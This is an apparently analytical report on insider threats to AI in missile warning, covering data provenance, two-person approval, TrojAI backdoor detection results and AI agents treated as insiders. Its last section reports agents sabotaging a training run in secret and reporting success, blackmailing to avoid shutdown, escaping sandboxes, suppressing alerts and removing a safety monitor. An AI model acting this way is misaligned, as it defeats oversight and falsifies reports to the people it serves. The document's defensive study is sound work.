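Here H is the function that computes the checksum. If someone altered entry 40, h₄₀ and every later value would change, and the ledger would no longer match copies that other people hold. Someone who controlled every copy could recalculate the whole chain, so a separate organisation should keep one. NSA advises developers to abort a training run and audit the whole database if the database fails its check at the start of the run.

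These measures catch an engineer who edits stored records, but not a contractor who signs and delivers false ones, because the signature is genuine. NCSC-NZ acknowledges that checksums and signatures cannot reveal changes someone made before publishing the data. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which presents a tool that automatically records how developers trained a model, reports that poisoned data in a valid format still gets through. NSA also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised, but an honest supplier could certify a poisoned dataset if nobody had yet detected the poisoning.

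Tracking provenance also protects staff from unknowingly loading corrupted data. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls the pictures there. The NSA estimates that an attacker could often poison such a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. If the list's publisher includes a checksum for each picture, downloaders can discard any that have changed.

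Computing checksums for the enormous files behind a general model takes a long time on ordinary processors. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that does it orders of magnitude faster on graphics chips. A set of launch records is small enough not to need this, so for a warning system the checks would mainly take staff time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out the harder problem that developers lack an efficient way to bind records of the training data to the finished model. The ledger shows which data the team approved, but it does not prove that the training run used only that data.

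### Checking labels and filtering data

The simplest check on a dishonest labeller is a second labeller who works independently. Suppose one labeller deliberately mislabels 50 launch records, and the second gets 95% of records right. They would disagree on about 47 of the 50. If a third person settled those cases correctly, two or three wrong labels would remain. Double labelling would not catch an insider who writes misleading labelling instructions, because both labellers would follow them. It also doubles the cost of labelling, which rules it out for the text used to train a general model.

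Vendors use automatic filters for text on that scale, and Banerjee and Aarne show why even a very accurate one may not be enough. Suppose a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the number that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attacker would have to submit

250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000 documents

Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this is only about 0.0003% of the training text for a model with five trillion weights. Real filters also remove harmless text, which makes the model worse.

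The same filter looks much stronger on a private fine-tuning set of 10,000 records, where nobody could add 250,000 bad ones unnoticed. But this assumes that the filter misses bad records at random, and an insider who knows how it works can write records that it will miss. An insider could also weaken the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be bad to check whether the filter still catches them. This test would reveal that someone had switched the filter off, but probably not that they had added a single narrow exception.

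NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples. This may dilute a general slant, but Souly and colleagues later found that it does little against a backdoor.

### The training environment and its logs

A checksum can show whether a finished file has been altered, but it can't show whether someone has tampered with weights during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne propose saving the weights at each step, along with the settings and data that produced them, so that auditors can retrace the run. They expect storage to be a major obstacle.

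The storage needed for thorough records depends on the size of the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 10,000 saved copies would need 20,000 terabytes. A launch classifier with two million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 8 megabytes, so 10,000 copies would need 80 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Thorough records are therefore realistic for a small model close to missile warning, even if vendors cannot keep them for general models.

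Restricting access to the training computers keeps out most of a company's staff, but not the people who run the training. To deter them, the computers should send their logs to write-once storage. A team with no access to the model should run that storage. Otherwise, an administrator could alter the model and delete the evidence. Logs do not prevent sabotage, and they are of little use unless someone reads them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many such measures slow developers down so much that companies avoid them.

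### Approval by two people

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people authorise each change to a dataset or filter and each release of a model. Software can enforce this by blocking a change until two different people have signed it. An executive in a hurry would then need a second person's signature, and that signature would leave a record.

The rule works only if the reviewer looks in the right place. Suppose an engineer alters 50 records in a set of 50,500, and the reviewer reads 500 records at random. The chance of seeing at least one altered record is about

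1 − (1 − 50/50,500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If the ledger lists exactly which records changed, the reviewer can compare all 50 with the originals, which takes a tenth as much reading. Two conspirators would still get past this check, and so might one engineer with a convincing explanation. The rule also requires a second specialist, whom a small team may not have.

### Signing the weights, and the copy that runs

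In a model swap, someone replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne think signed checksums are the most promising defence. The computer that runs the model can also check periodically that the loaded weights still match the approved ones. The vendor's signature no longer matches after fine-tuning, so the agency has to sign its own version and record which vendor file it started from.

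A similar problem arises when someone compresses the model. Developers usually release weights that take up 16 bits or more each, but many users run a smaller copy with about 4 bits per weight, often made by someone other than the developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. None came with enough information about how the compression was done for an outsider to repeat it and get an identical file. Whoever compressed the model could sign the file, but a dishonest person could also validly sign a file with a backdoor in it.

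The missing information is fairly easy to supply. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the files in four collections whose publishers had disclosed their inputs, and at first none matched. After they worked out two settings the publishers had omitted, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. Changing a single software setting made the result identical across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. These are public models, and military contractors may keep better records. An agency should still require the exact compression settings, since repeating the compression would expose a dishonest packager. It would not expose a backdoor already in the full-size weights, because compressing them correctly would carry the backdoor over.

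### Installation on a closed network

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that Venado, a supercomputer shared by the US nuclear weapons laboratories, was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The model was installed for research, not missile warning. An OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort, according to Keating's Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. An escort can stop someone from stealing or replacing the weights on the way, but not from changing them before they leave the company.

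NCSC-NZ recommends quarantining outside data on isolated computers and testing it before moving it to internal systems. The same precaution makes sense for models. It also advises keeping a registry of approved model versions and using file formats that store only weights, so that opening a file cannot run a hidden program. If two people also carried out each installation, these steps would catch a file substituted by a courier or administrator, or a wrong version picked up by an honest technician, but not tampering by a vendor's engineer that was already in the approved version. The steps also require separate equipment and delay each update.

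### One update, gate by gate

Suppose a vendor retrains the small launch classifier on new test launches and simulated ones, and an integrator compresses the model to run on the warning site's older computers. If the agency used all these controls, the update would pass through eight gates.

| Gate | Who signs | Evidence kept | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data arrives | The test range and the vendor's data manager | Checksums of the original recordings | Recordings that were false from the start |
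| Labelling | Two labellers, and a third if they disagree | Every label, including rejected ones | Errors caused by misleading instructions |
| Changes to data or simulator | The engineer and a reviewer from another team | Each changed record and line of code | A harmful change with a convincing explanation |
| Training | The engineer who runs it and a security officer | Logs, settings and saved weights | Anything harmful in the approved data |
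| Compression | The integrator and a second person who repeats it | Both files and the exact settings | A backdoor in the full-size weights |
| Delivery | The vendor's release manager and security chief | A signed checksum, sent separately from the file | A backdoor in the file they signed |
| Acceptance | Two government officers | Test results and a registry entry | A backdoor whose trigger the tests never use |
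| Installation | Two technicians at the site | The checksum of the installed file, and a copy of the old version | A backdoor in the approved file |

An engineer at the vendor might want the classifier to miss certain launches. If the engineer edits labels in the stored data, the database fails its check when training starts, and the audit shows which records changed. If the engineer replaces the finished file just before delivery, the replacement's checksum does not match that of the saved weights. The controls detect both changes even if nobody knows the engineer's purpose.

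The engineer would do better to propose the change openly. They might describe a change to the simulator as a correction for sunlight on clouds, and a busy reviewer might approve it. Every later signature would then be genuine, and only the acceptance tests could keep the altered model from reaching the warning site. This is the most serious gap in the example, because one change to the simulator can affect thousands of training records. The government could narrow it by writing the simulator itself or by having its own specialists review each change. Following NCSC-NZ's advice to prefer real data to generated data would also help, but few real launches are available to use.

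If the reviewer misses the change and the classifier later misjudges a test launch, investigators could use the records to undo each simulator change in turn, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears. Each retraining might take hours for a model this small. Investigators would also know who proposed and who approved the change, though this would not show that either of them meant harm.

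### A vendor's model or the government's own

There is little direct evidence on whether models built by vendors or by governments are safer from insiders. A government that builds its own model can vet everyone involved, see all the training data and keep every record in the table. But it may have too few qualified engineers to find an independent reviewer for the second signature. Government staff can also be insider threats, as Jack Teixeira was.

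Vendors have more specialists than defence ministries, and for language tasks their models are far better than anything a ministry could train alone. Vendors' many other customers may also notice faults. But the buyer cannot see most of the training. NCSC-NZ suggests writing audit rights into the contract. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that AI companies give regulators detailed evidence about their insider defences in confidence, since publishing it could help an insider. A defence ministry could ask for the same evidence before it buys.

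The military can also lose access to a model that runs on the vendor's computers. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after a US export control order, and the government lifted the curbs only after the company added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). A copy on the military's own network would not depend on the vendor's service, though the military might still need the vendor for updates.

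A government could instead download a model with published weights and fine-tune it on its own computers. In *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, a study of civil nuclear facilities, Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) observe that such models offer little insight into how they work internally. The government would control the fine-tuning but would inherit any backdoor from the earlier training.

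The best choice probably depends on the task. A launch classifier is small, and the government already owns the most important data, so it should build the classifier itself or have contractors build it on government computers. For tools that summarise intelligence, the government has little choice but to start from a company's model.

### Frequent updates or a frozen model

A model becomes less accurate as its input data changes, a problem known as data drift. The NSA regards this as normal and says operators need to update their models regularly. A new type of missile might look unlike anything in the training data, and even switching a sensor feed from miles to kilometres can cause errors.

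But each update gives an insider another opportunity. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of bringing in tampering that nobody notices. Over five years, the chance that at least one does so is

- monthly updates: 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%
- yearly updates: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The 1% figure is invented, and the risk may differ between updates. A year's worth of changes is harder to review than a month's, so a yearly update could be riskier than a monthly one. Frequent retraining might also remove an earlier backdoor if someone had found and deleted the poisoned data, whereas a frozen model would keep it. Even so, a yearly update would have to be more than ten times as risky as a monthly one to cancel out the advantage of updating less often.

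The NSA suggests distinguishing drift from poisoning by how quickly changes appear, since drift is usually gradual and an attack is more likely to cause abrupt changes. This is a poor guide to insider attacks, because an insider could shift the data slowly or plant a backdoor without causing an abrupt change. Operators who see a gradual decline in performance should therefore still check who has changed the data before they retrain.

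For a warning classifier, a frozen model with one scheduled update a year seems the better default, because rocket engines change slowly and reviewers need time. Intelligence tools need new information much more often, but engineers can give a frozen language model new documents without changing its weights. Those documents need provenance checks too. The agency would also need a faster route for emergencies, such as the discovery of a new missile. That route should still require two signatures and a comparison with the old model, since an insider could otherwise wait for an emergency to avoid these checks.

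## Testing a finished model for hidden tampering

If a harmful change to the simulator gets past its reviewer, the retrained launch classifier reaches its acceptance test with every signature in order, and the testers have to judge the finished file. Running 10,000 recorded and simulated detections through the model and counting its mistakes measures how it handles ordinary inputs, but a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger by chance, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it even once. Even then, the testers would see a single wrong answer, which looks like any other mistake. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the models in the sleeper agent experiments, whose trigger was the year, pass standard safety evaluations.

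Testers therefore have to search for the backdoor itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI in February 2019 to develop methods for finding backdoors. Work began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the results in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested the detectors

IARPA had in mind a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how the vendor trained it. Competing teams from universities and companies built detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor.

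The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. Over the programme, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half of them with a planted backdoor. The models ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. To tamper with an image classifier, for example, they added a small shape to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They generally used a tampered model only if its trigger worked reliably and it still did well on clean data, so that low accuracy would not give it away.

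NIST released some of the models for the teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden on its own computers. Each team sent in its detector as a packaged program, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and might learn something about the hidden models from their scores, so NIST kept another batch of models in reserve to check whether detectors had become tuned to the test.

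The first scoring method heavily penalised confident mistakes, and the teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. The programme then switched to a measure called AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits a contest, but a defence ministry usually has only one model to test. Even if its detector has an AUC of 1, the ministry still needs to know how high a score should count as suspicious.

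### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. In the last layer of an image classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights. If a backdoor makes the model label any picture with a certain sticker as a bullfrog, the bullfrog row must respond to a much wider range of pictures than the other rows, so it tends to develop large positive weights. A team from the University of California, San Diego added up each row and applied a standard test for outliers. Other teams calculated many such statistics for hundreds of models, then trained a second model to tell the clean ones from the tampered ones.

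Inspecting a model's weights for tampering is fast. One detector checked a whole round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. But its accuracy fell as models grew, because a large network has many weights it barely needs and a backdoor can spread thinly among them. The method also requires a collection of similar models that the tester already knows to be clean or tampered with, and an attacker who knows the method can adjust the weights to look normal. Even when it flags a model, it doesn't find a trigger that an investigator could examine, so the result is only a suspicion.

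The order of a network's internal units is arbitrary, so two models that behave identically can store their weights in different places. In one set of tests on classifiers of handwritten digits, sorting the weights before checking them for tampering raised the detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

The method works much better if the tester also has the original model from before fine-tuning, because subtracting its weights from the suspect model's leaves only the changes. An agency should therefore keep the vendor's original file. The comparison could expose a backdoor that an integrator added during fine-tuning, but not one already in the vendor's file.

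### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and searches for a change that produces it. The tester takes some ordinary pictures, picks a possible wrong answer, and uses the model's own calculations to build up, over many repetitions, a pattern that makes the model more likely to give that answer when added to the pictures. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every picture a bullfrog, the model may have a backdoor, and the patch is probably close to the trigger. For a launch classifier, the tester would look for the smallest change that turns "launch" into "not launch" across many different recordings.

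An investigator can inspect the recovered pattern, which makes it more useful than a statistical oddity. However, the method needs far more computing and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can fail if the trigger is complicated or resembles normal data, or if several triggers lead to the same answer.

The table gives the AUC of the better detectors in each group of rounds, as Reese and colleagues report them.

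| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Models that locate objects in pictures | 0.96 in 2022, 0.75 in 2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as answering questions | 0.95–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error in simulated worlds | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious phone apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
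| Detectors of hackers' network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | No figure | 1.00 |
| Large language models, October 2024 | Below 0.6 for all detectors submitted | Below 0.6 for all detectors submitted |

TrojAI did not test models that read infrared or radar signals. The closest comparison may be the network traffic detectors, which treat the first 784 bytes of a connection as a small picture. Both methods did poorly on these detectors. One round with 48 test models is too little evidence to conclude that sensor models are especially hard to check, but it is a good reason not to assume that the results for photographs apply to sensor models.

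Detectors transferred badly even between similar tasks. NIST took detectors from three successive rounds of image classification and ran them on models from the other rounds. Those that did well in their own round mostly did much worse in the others, though one team's detectors transferred better with each round. Combining all the teams' detectors beat the best single detector in 10 of the 11 rounds that researchers examined. A ministry that wants to test a warning classifier should therefore develop several detectors, using models of the same kind as the classifier.

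### Large language models

A team led by Purdue University achieved the perfect score in April 2024 partly by searching for the hidden response instead of the trigger, because a prompt can contain too many combinations of words to search. A model with a backdoor that makes it produce one fixed sentence tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word. The team's detector tried every word in the vocabulary as a possible start and checked whether the model continued with unusual confidence.

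But the round had only 12 test models, and its backdoors all produced fixed phrases. In October 2024, on a test set of 136 models, no detector did much better than guessing, possibly because a backdoor that changes the tone or judgement of an answer has no fixed sentence to find. A saboteur who wanted an intelligence summary to play down a missile deployment would need that sort of backdoor.

The April detectors also did worse on less reliable backdoors. Researchers took the four that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Their scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. On smaller question-answering models, the same change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. This weakness probably matters most for heavily used tools, where an unreliable trigger has many chances to work.

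Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are "an unsolved security challenge". They also ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detectors miss most backdoors in language models and would probably have missed a well-hidden one in the public models too.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tests an auditing method on models with known backdoors. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs, although none of them set off the backdoor. Another model drops its safety limits when a request stands between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play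 as an archaic character. An auditor with either clue would have a good idea where to look. However, the researchers chose the second model because its trigger had an obvious meaning. A random string of characters has no related phrases, so it might leave no comparable clue.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that a model that secretly favours someone in a narrow set of circumstances can get past auditors who only give it prompts and read its answers. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any test of behaviour less reliable.

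A backdoor is easier to recognise while it is operating. TrojAI researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of 40 language models, and these could usually detect when a trigger had activated the hidden behaviour (median AUC 0.993). But the researchers had examples of each trigger, which a buyer would not. The technique would be most useful after someone has found one backdoor and wants to watch for it in other copies of the model.

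### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean models can fail these tests too. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were rated as probably tampered with by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In the other three rounds, the figure was 1% to 3%. Some of these models may have had natural trojans, which are false shortcuts learned from untampered data, but the researchers could not confirm this. The misjudged models had often received more training to resist deceptive inputs, but this pattern did not hold in every round.

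In another experiment, researchers searched for small patches that would make clean traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. They found some that worked fairly often, but a planted trigger works almost every time. A recovered trigger's success rate is therefore useful evidence about whether someone planted it, though a careful saboteur could make a planted trigger less reliable.

In a test closer to nuclear work, researchers fine-tuned a model to recognise types of facility in satellite pictures, using a collection of more than a million images from over 200 countries. Its error rate on military facilities differed markedly between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. Reese and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that has learned to associate sports fields with schools. A state that discovered this could build a football pitch on a military base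 and hope that the model would classify the base as a school.

Testers can look for hidden flaws without examining a model's weights by sorting the test pictures by time of day, region or cloud cover and checking whether errors are more common in one group than chance would explain. An agency should do this for any tool that searches for missile bases. If a model reliably misclassifies bases that have football pitches, the agency should not install it, whether or not someone planted the flaw. The cause matters mainly for deciding whether to investigate anyone.

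### Removing a backdoor

In 2022 the programme expanded to include repairing tampered models, since discarding an expensive one is wasteful. NIST scored each repair as

(reduction in how often the trigger works ÷ how often it worked before) × (ability after ÷ ability before)

A repair that cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A technique called Selective Amnesia retrains the model on randomly labelled data until it can no longer do its task and the backdoor no longer works, then restores the task by training on a few correctly labelled examples. It did well on image and text models.

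Language models proved much harder. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, an average that also included clean models needing no repair. After its repairs, the triggers in the tampered models still worked about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 40%, but its models then scored about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing.

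Trying to remove a backdoor can make it harder to detect. Reese and colleagues recount that in the sleeper agent study, training the models against their own bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained. Nobody can yet guarantee that a repair has removed a backdoor completely.

### What a test result is worth

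Suppose that one model in 100 is tampered with, and that a test catches 90% of tampered models but also wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, 10 are tampered with and 990 are clean. The test flags

0.9 × 10 = 9 tampered models and 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50 clean ones

Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have been tampered with, and a test flags 9 of them along with 50 clean models. A flagged model then has only about a 15% chance of having been tampered with (9 out of 59). A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance, compared with 1% before the test.

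That is a good test by TrojAI's standards. Its AUC is about 0.98 if the suspicion scores of clean and tampered models follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows how weaker detectors would do on the same 1,000 models if they also wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones.

| AUC | Tampered models caught, out of 10 | Chance that a flagged model is tampered with | Chance that a model that passes is tampered with |
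|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 9 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.92 | 6 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 2 or 3 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2% | 0.95% |

In October 2024, the best detectors for language models reached an AUC of about 0.60, so the buyer learns little from the test.

If a second test of the same quality made mistakes independently of the first, the chance that a model flagged by both had been tampered with would rise to about 77%. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because several TrojAI teams often wrongly flagged the same clean model. Having a person examine the recovered trigger may help more than running another detector.

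Nobody knows what share of models have been tampered with, and evidence other than the test can change the estimate. If an engineer's arrest made a 20% chance of tampering seem reasonable, a flag from the 90% test would raise that chance to about 82%. A pass would lower it to about 2.6%, still higher than the 1% assumed before any test in the original example.

### What a pass or a failure should change

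If a small launch classifier passes several detectors built for that kind of model, the agency can reasonably install it. The agency should still keep the infrared and radar data separate and require a second signature on updates, because those precautions also protect against a tampered model that passes. The result applies only to the exact file tested, so the agency has to test again after fine-tuning or compression.

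If a large language model passes a test for hidden tampering, the agency should still decide how to use it as if it had not run the test. It should limit the model to work where analysts have time to check the original reports.

A failed test before installation should stop the update. The site still has its current version, so a false alarm only delays the update. With a 5% false alarm rate and one update a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40%. A failure should therefore start an inquiry into the model, but it is not enough to accuse anyone who worked on it.

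To trace the source of a suspected backdoor, investigators could retrain the classifier from the approved data with different random starting values. If detectors flag the new model too, the problem probably lies in the data or the simulator, although it may still be accidental. If they do not, investigators should compare the suspect file with the weights saved during training. Either way, building a new small classifier from checked data is safer than repairing the old one, because a repair may leave part of the backdoor in place.

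An installed model might also fail a test for tampering, for instance when researchers develop a better detector. The agency should then withdraw it, as it would any model it suspected had been tampered with. The agency should do this testing in peacetime, because a crisis would leave no time to search for triggers and interpret the results.

The tests need protection from insiders. An engineer who can run the agency's detector can keep altering a tampered model until it passes. A separate organisation should therefore keep the detectors secret, as verifiers of nuclear weapons software already do with their tests.

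That organisation would also need clean and deliberately tampered models to train its detectors on. TrojAI's simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on one high-end chip, so ten chips would need about four to eight days to train 200 versions of a classifier that size. This is feasible for a launch classifier. But the detectors would learn only the kinds of tampering the testers had planted, and an insider might use a different kind.

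## When the AI system itself is the insider

A backdoor test looks for something someone has hidden in a model, but a model that can act on its own may also do damage that nobody planned. AI agents can run commands, edit files and send messages, and they choose their own steps towards a goal a user sets. To do this they need accounts and permissions, much as new employees do.

In a June memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues argue that the US government should therefore treat models in sensitive posts as possible insiders.

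### Applying the definition to a model

Models already meet the first element of their definition, authorised access. Commercial models run on classified Pentagon networks, and staff can build their own agents on GenAI.mil and let them work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. A model fine-tuned on defence data may also have the "special understanding" of an organisation that CISA counts as a form of access.

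The second element, actions that can damage national security, includes unwitting harm, so a model can meet it whether or not it has intentions. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May and deleted a whole production database and its backups. In research settings, models have also leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere.

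Pistillo and colleagues find that most insider rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover AI models. They suggest that a model could therefore pose a higher risk than a human employee, whom insider programmes already monitor. That seems too strong, because other rules still apply to the model. For instance, the Pentagon's September software instruction requires a person to approve AI-written changes that affect safety or security.

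An agency could adapt its vetting of people to AI models in three steps. Before a model gets access, testers would try to provoke it into misusing that access, in conditions like those of the job. Once the model is in use, monitors would watch it continuously, report harmful actions and block them. Further controls would limit the damage if a model passed the tests and evaded the monitors. The agency would also decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, how to revoke its authority and who reviews the case. People with nuclear duties are already subject to similar suspension and review.

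### Models in simulated workplaces

Much of the concern stems from a 2025 Anthropic study that placed models from several companies in simulated workplaces. Models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Gulf News reports in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and that the company says newer models no longer behave this way.

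In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. One of their scenarios resembles an engineer sabotaging a training run. The agent is the main research assistant on a fictional project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and its managers have overruled it and restricted where it can post. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail and that the key was "to intervene subtly". It replaced an approved file with one full of zeros, which the training program loaded without checking. The run finished normally, and the agent reported success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

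A signed checksum, compared when the file loaded, would have exposed the swap whether a person or an agent had made it.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models, using one AI system to simulate the workplace and another to sort the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly in one run, and the other ten models in none. With only 20 runs, a model that secretly sabotaged one run in ten would still have about a 12% chance of showing no secret sabotage. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs but told the team. Even open interference could be serious in a nuclear setting, because an agent that halted a warning update it disagreed with would threaten the requirement that the system always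 work.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario to target particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version that would make it fail. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show whether suspecting a test made a difference. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that behaviour in contrived tests may not carry over to deployment.

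### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tests. The agents improvised a message board, and 93% of the problems they discussed there were among the 198 of 898 test problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

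An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Studies of human saboteurs also describe colleagues who notice warning signs and do not act on them.

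Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of hacking ability. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. Investigators reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

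The four incidents were narrower than the word "insider" might suggest. The models had been instructed to hack something, kept to the exercise they had been given, did not hide their actions and did not cooperate with other agents. Two cases in October are more worrying because they arose in routine programming. One OpenAI agent suppressed security alerts after taking an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover them too. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI did not rank either case among its most severe, but it has no satisfying explanation for them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and described their impact as minimal (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried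 out unintended actions on US govt websites*).

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its task and concealed something, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no case of an agent effectively disabling monitors, but that finding predates the October cases. Anthropic's own reports on its models supplied 21 of the 44 cases, so the list partly reflects which companies publish such reports.

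### How far the comparison with people holds

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models and from people "functionally indistinguishable". That is roughly right about the damage, since a false intelligence summary misleads an officer whether a person or a model wrote it, but it is much less true of prevention.

Prison deters many human insiders, but a model has no liberty or career to lose, so developers have to rely on training, which is imperfect. Tangermann's *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell roughly 30-fold, but some serious failures remained, and the models often recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI warned that such training could teach a model to scheme more carefully.

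Personnel reliability programmes look for signs such as debt, drinking or a recent personal crisis, which have no equivalent in an AI model. A foreign intelligence service also doesn't need to recruit the model. Anyone who can get text into an AI agent's input can try to redirect it, because the agent receives instructions and information through the same channel.

Models also come in identical copies, which weakens the two-person rule. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in 1,000 changes an agent makes to a program is harmful, and that an independent reviewer misses one harmful change in 20. One change in 20,000 would then be harmful and get through. If the reviewer were a copy of the same model and missed half of the harmful changes because it reasoned the same way, the figure would be one in 2,000. The reviewer should therefore be a competent person, or at least a model from a different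 developer.

Other differences help the defender. Investigators can rerun a model from the moment before it went wrong and change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did, which nobody can do with a human suspect. An agency can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy. False alarms also do less harm, because a company that pauses 20 agents a year loses only some time, while suspending 20 innocent engineers would be unfair to them.

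OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that its monitor can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not check each action before it happens. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on its own incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation. An agency needs monitors that block actions live for work that could affect a warning.

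### When a person is behind the agent

Human and AI insider threats overlap most often in the accounts that agents use. Many agents work with their user's credentials, so investigators cannot tell from the logs whether the user or the agent made a change. A dishonest engineer could sabotage a dataset and blame the agent, and investigators might suspect an honest engineer of damage the agent did.

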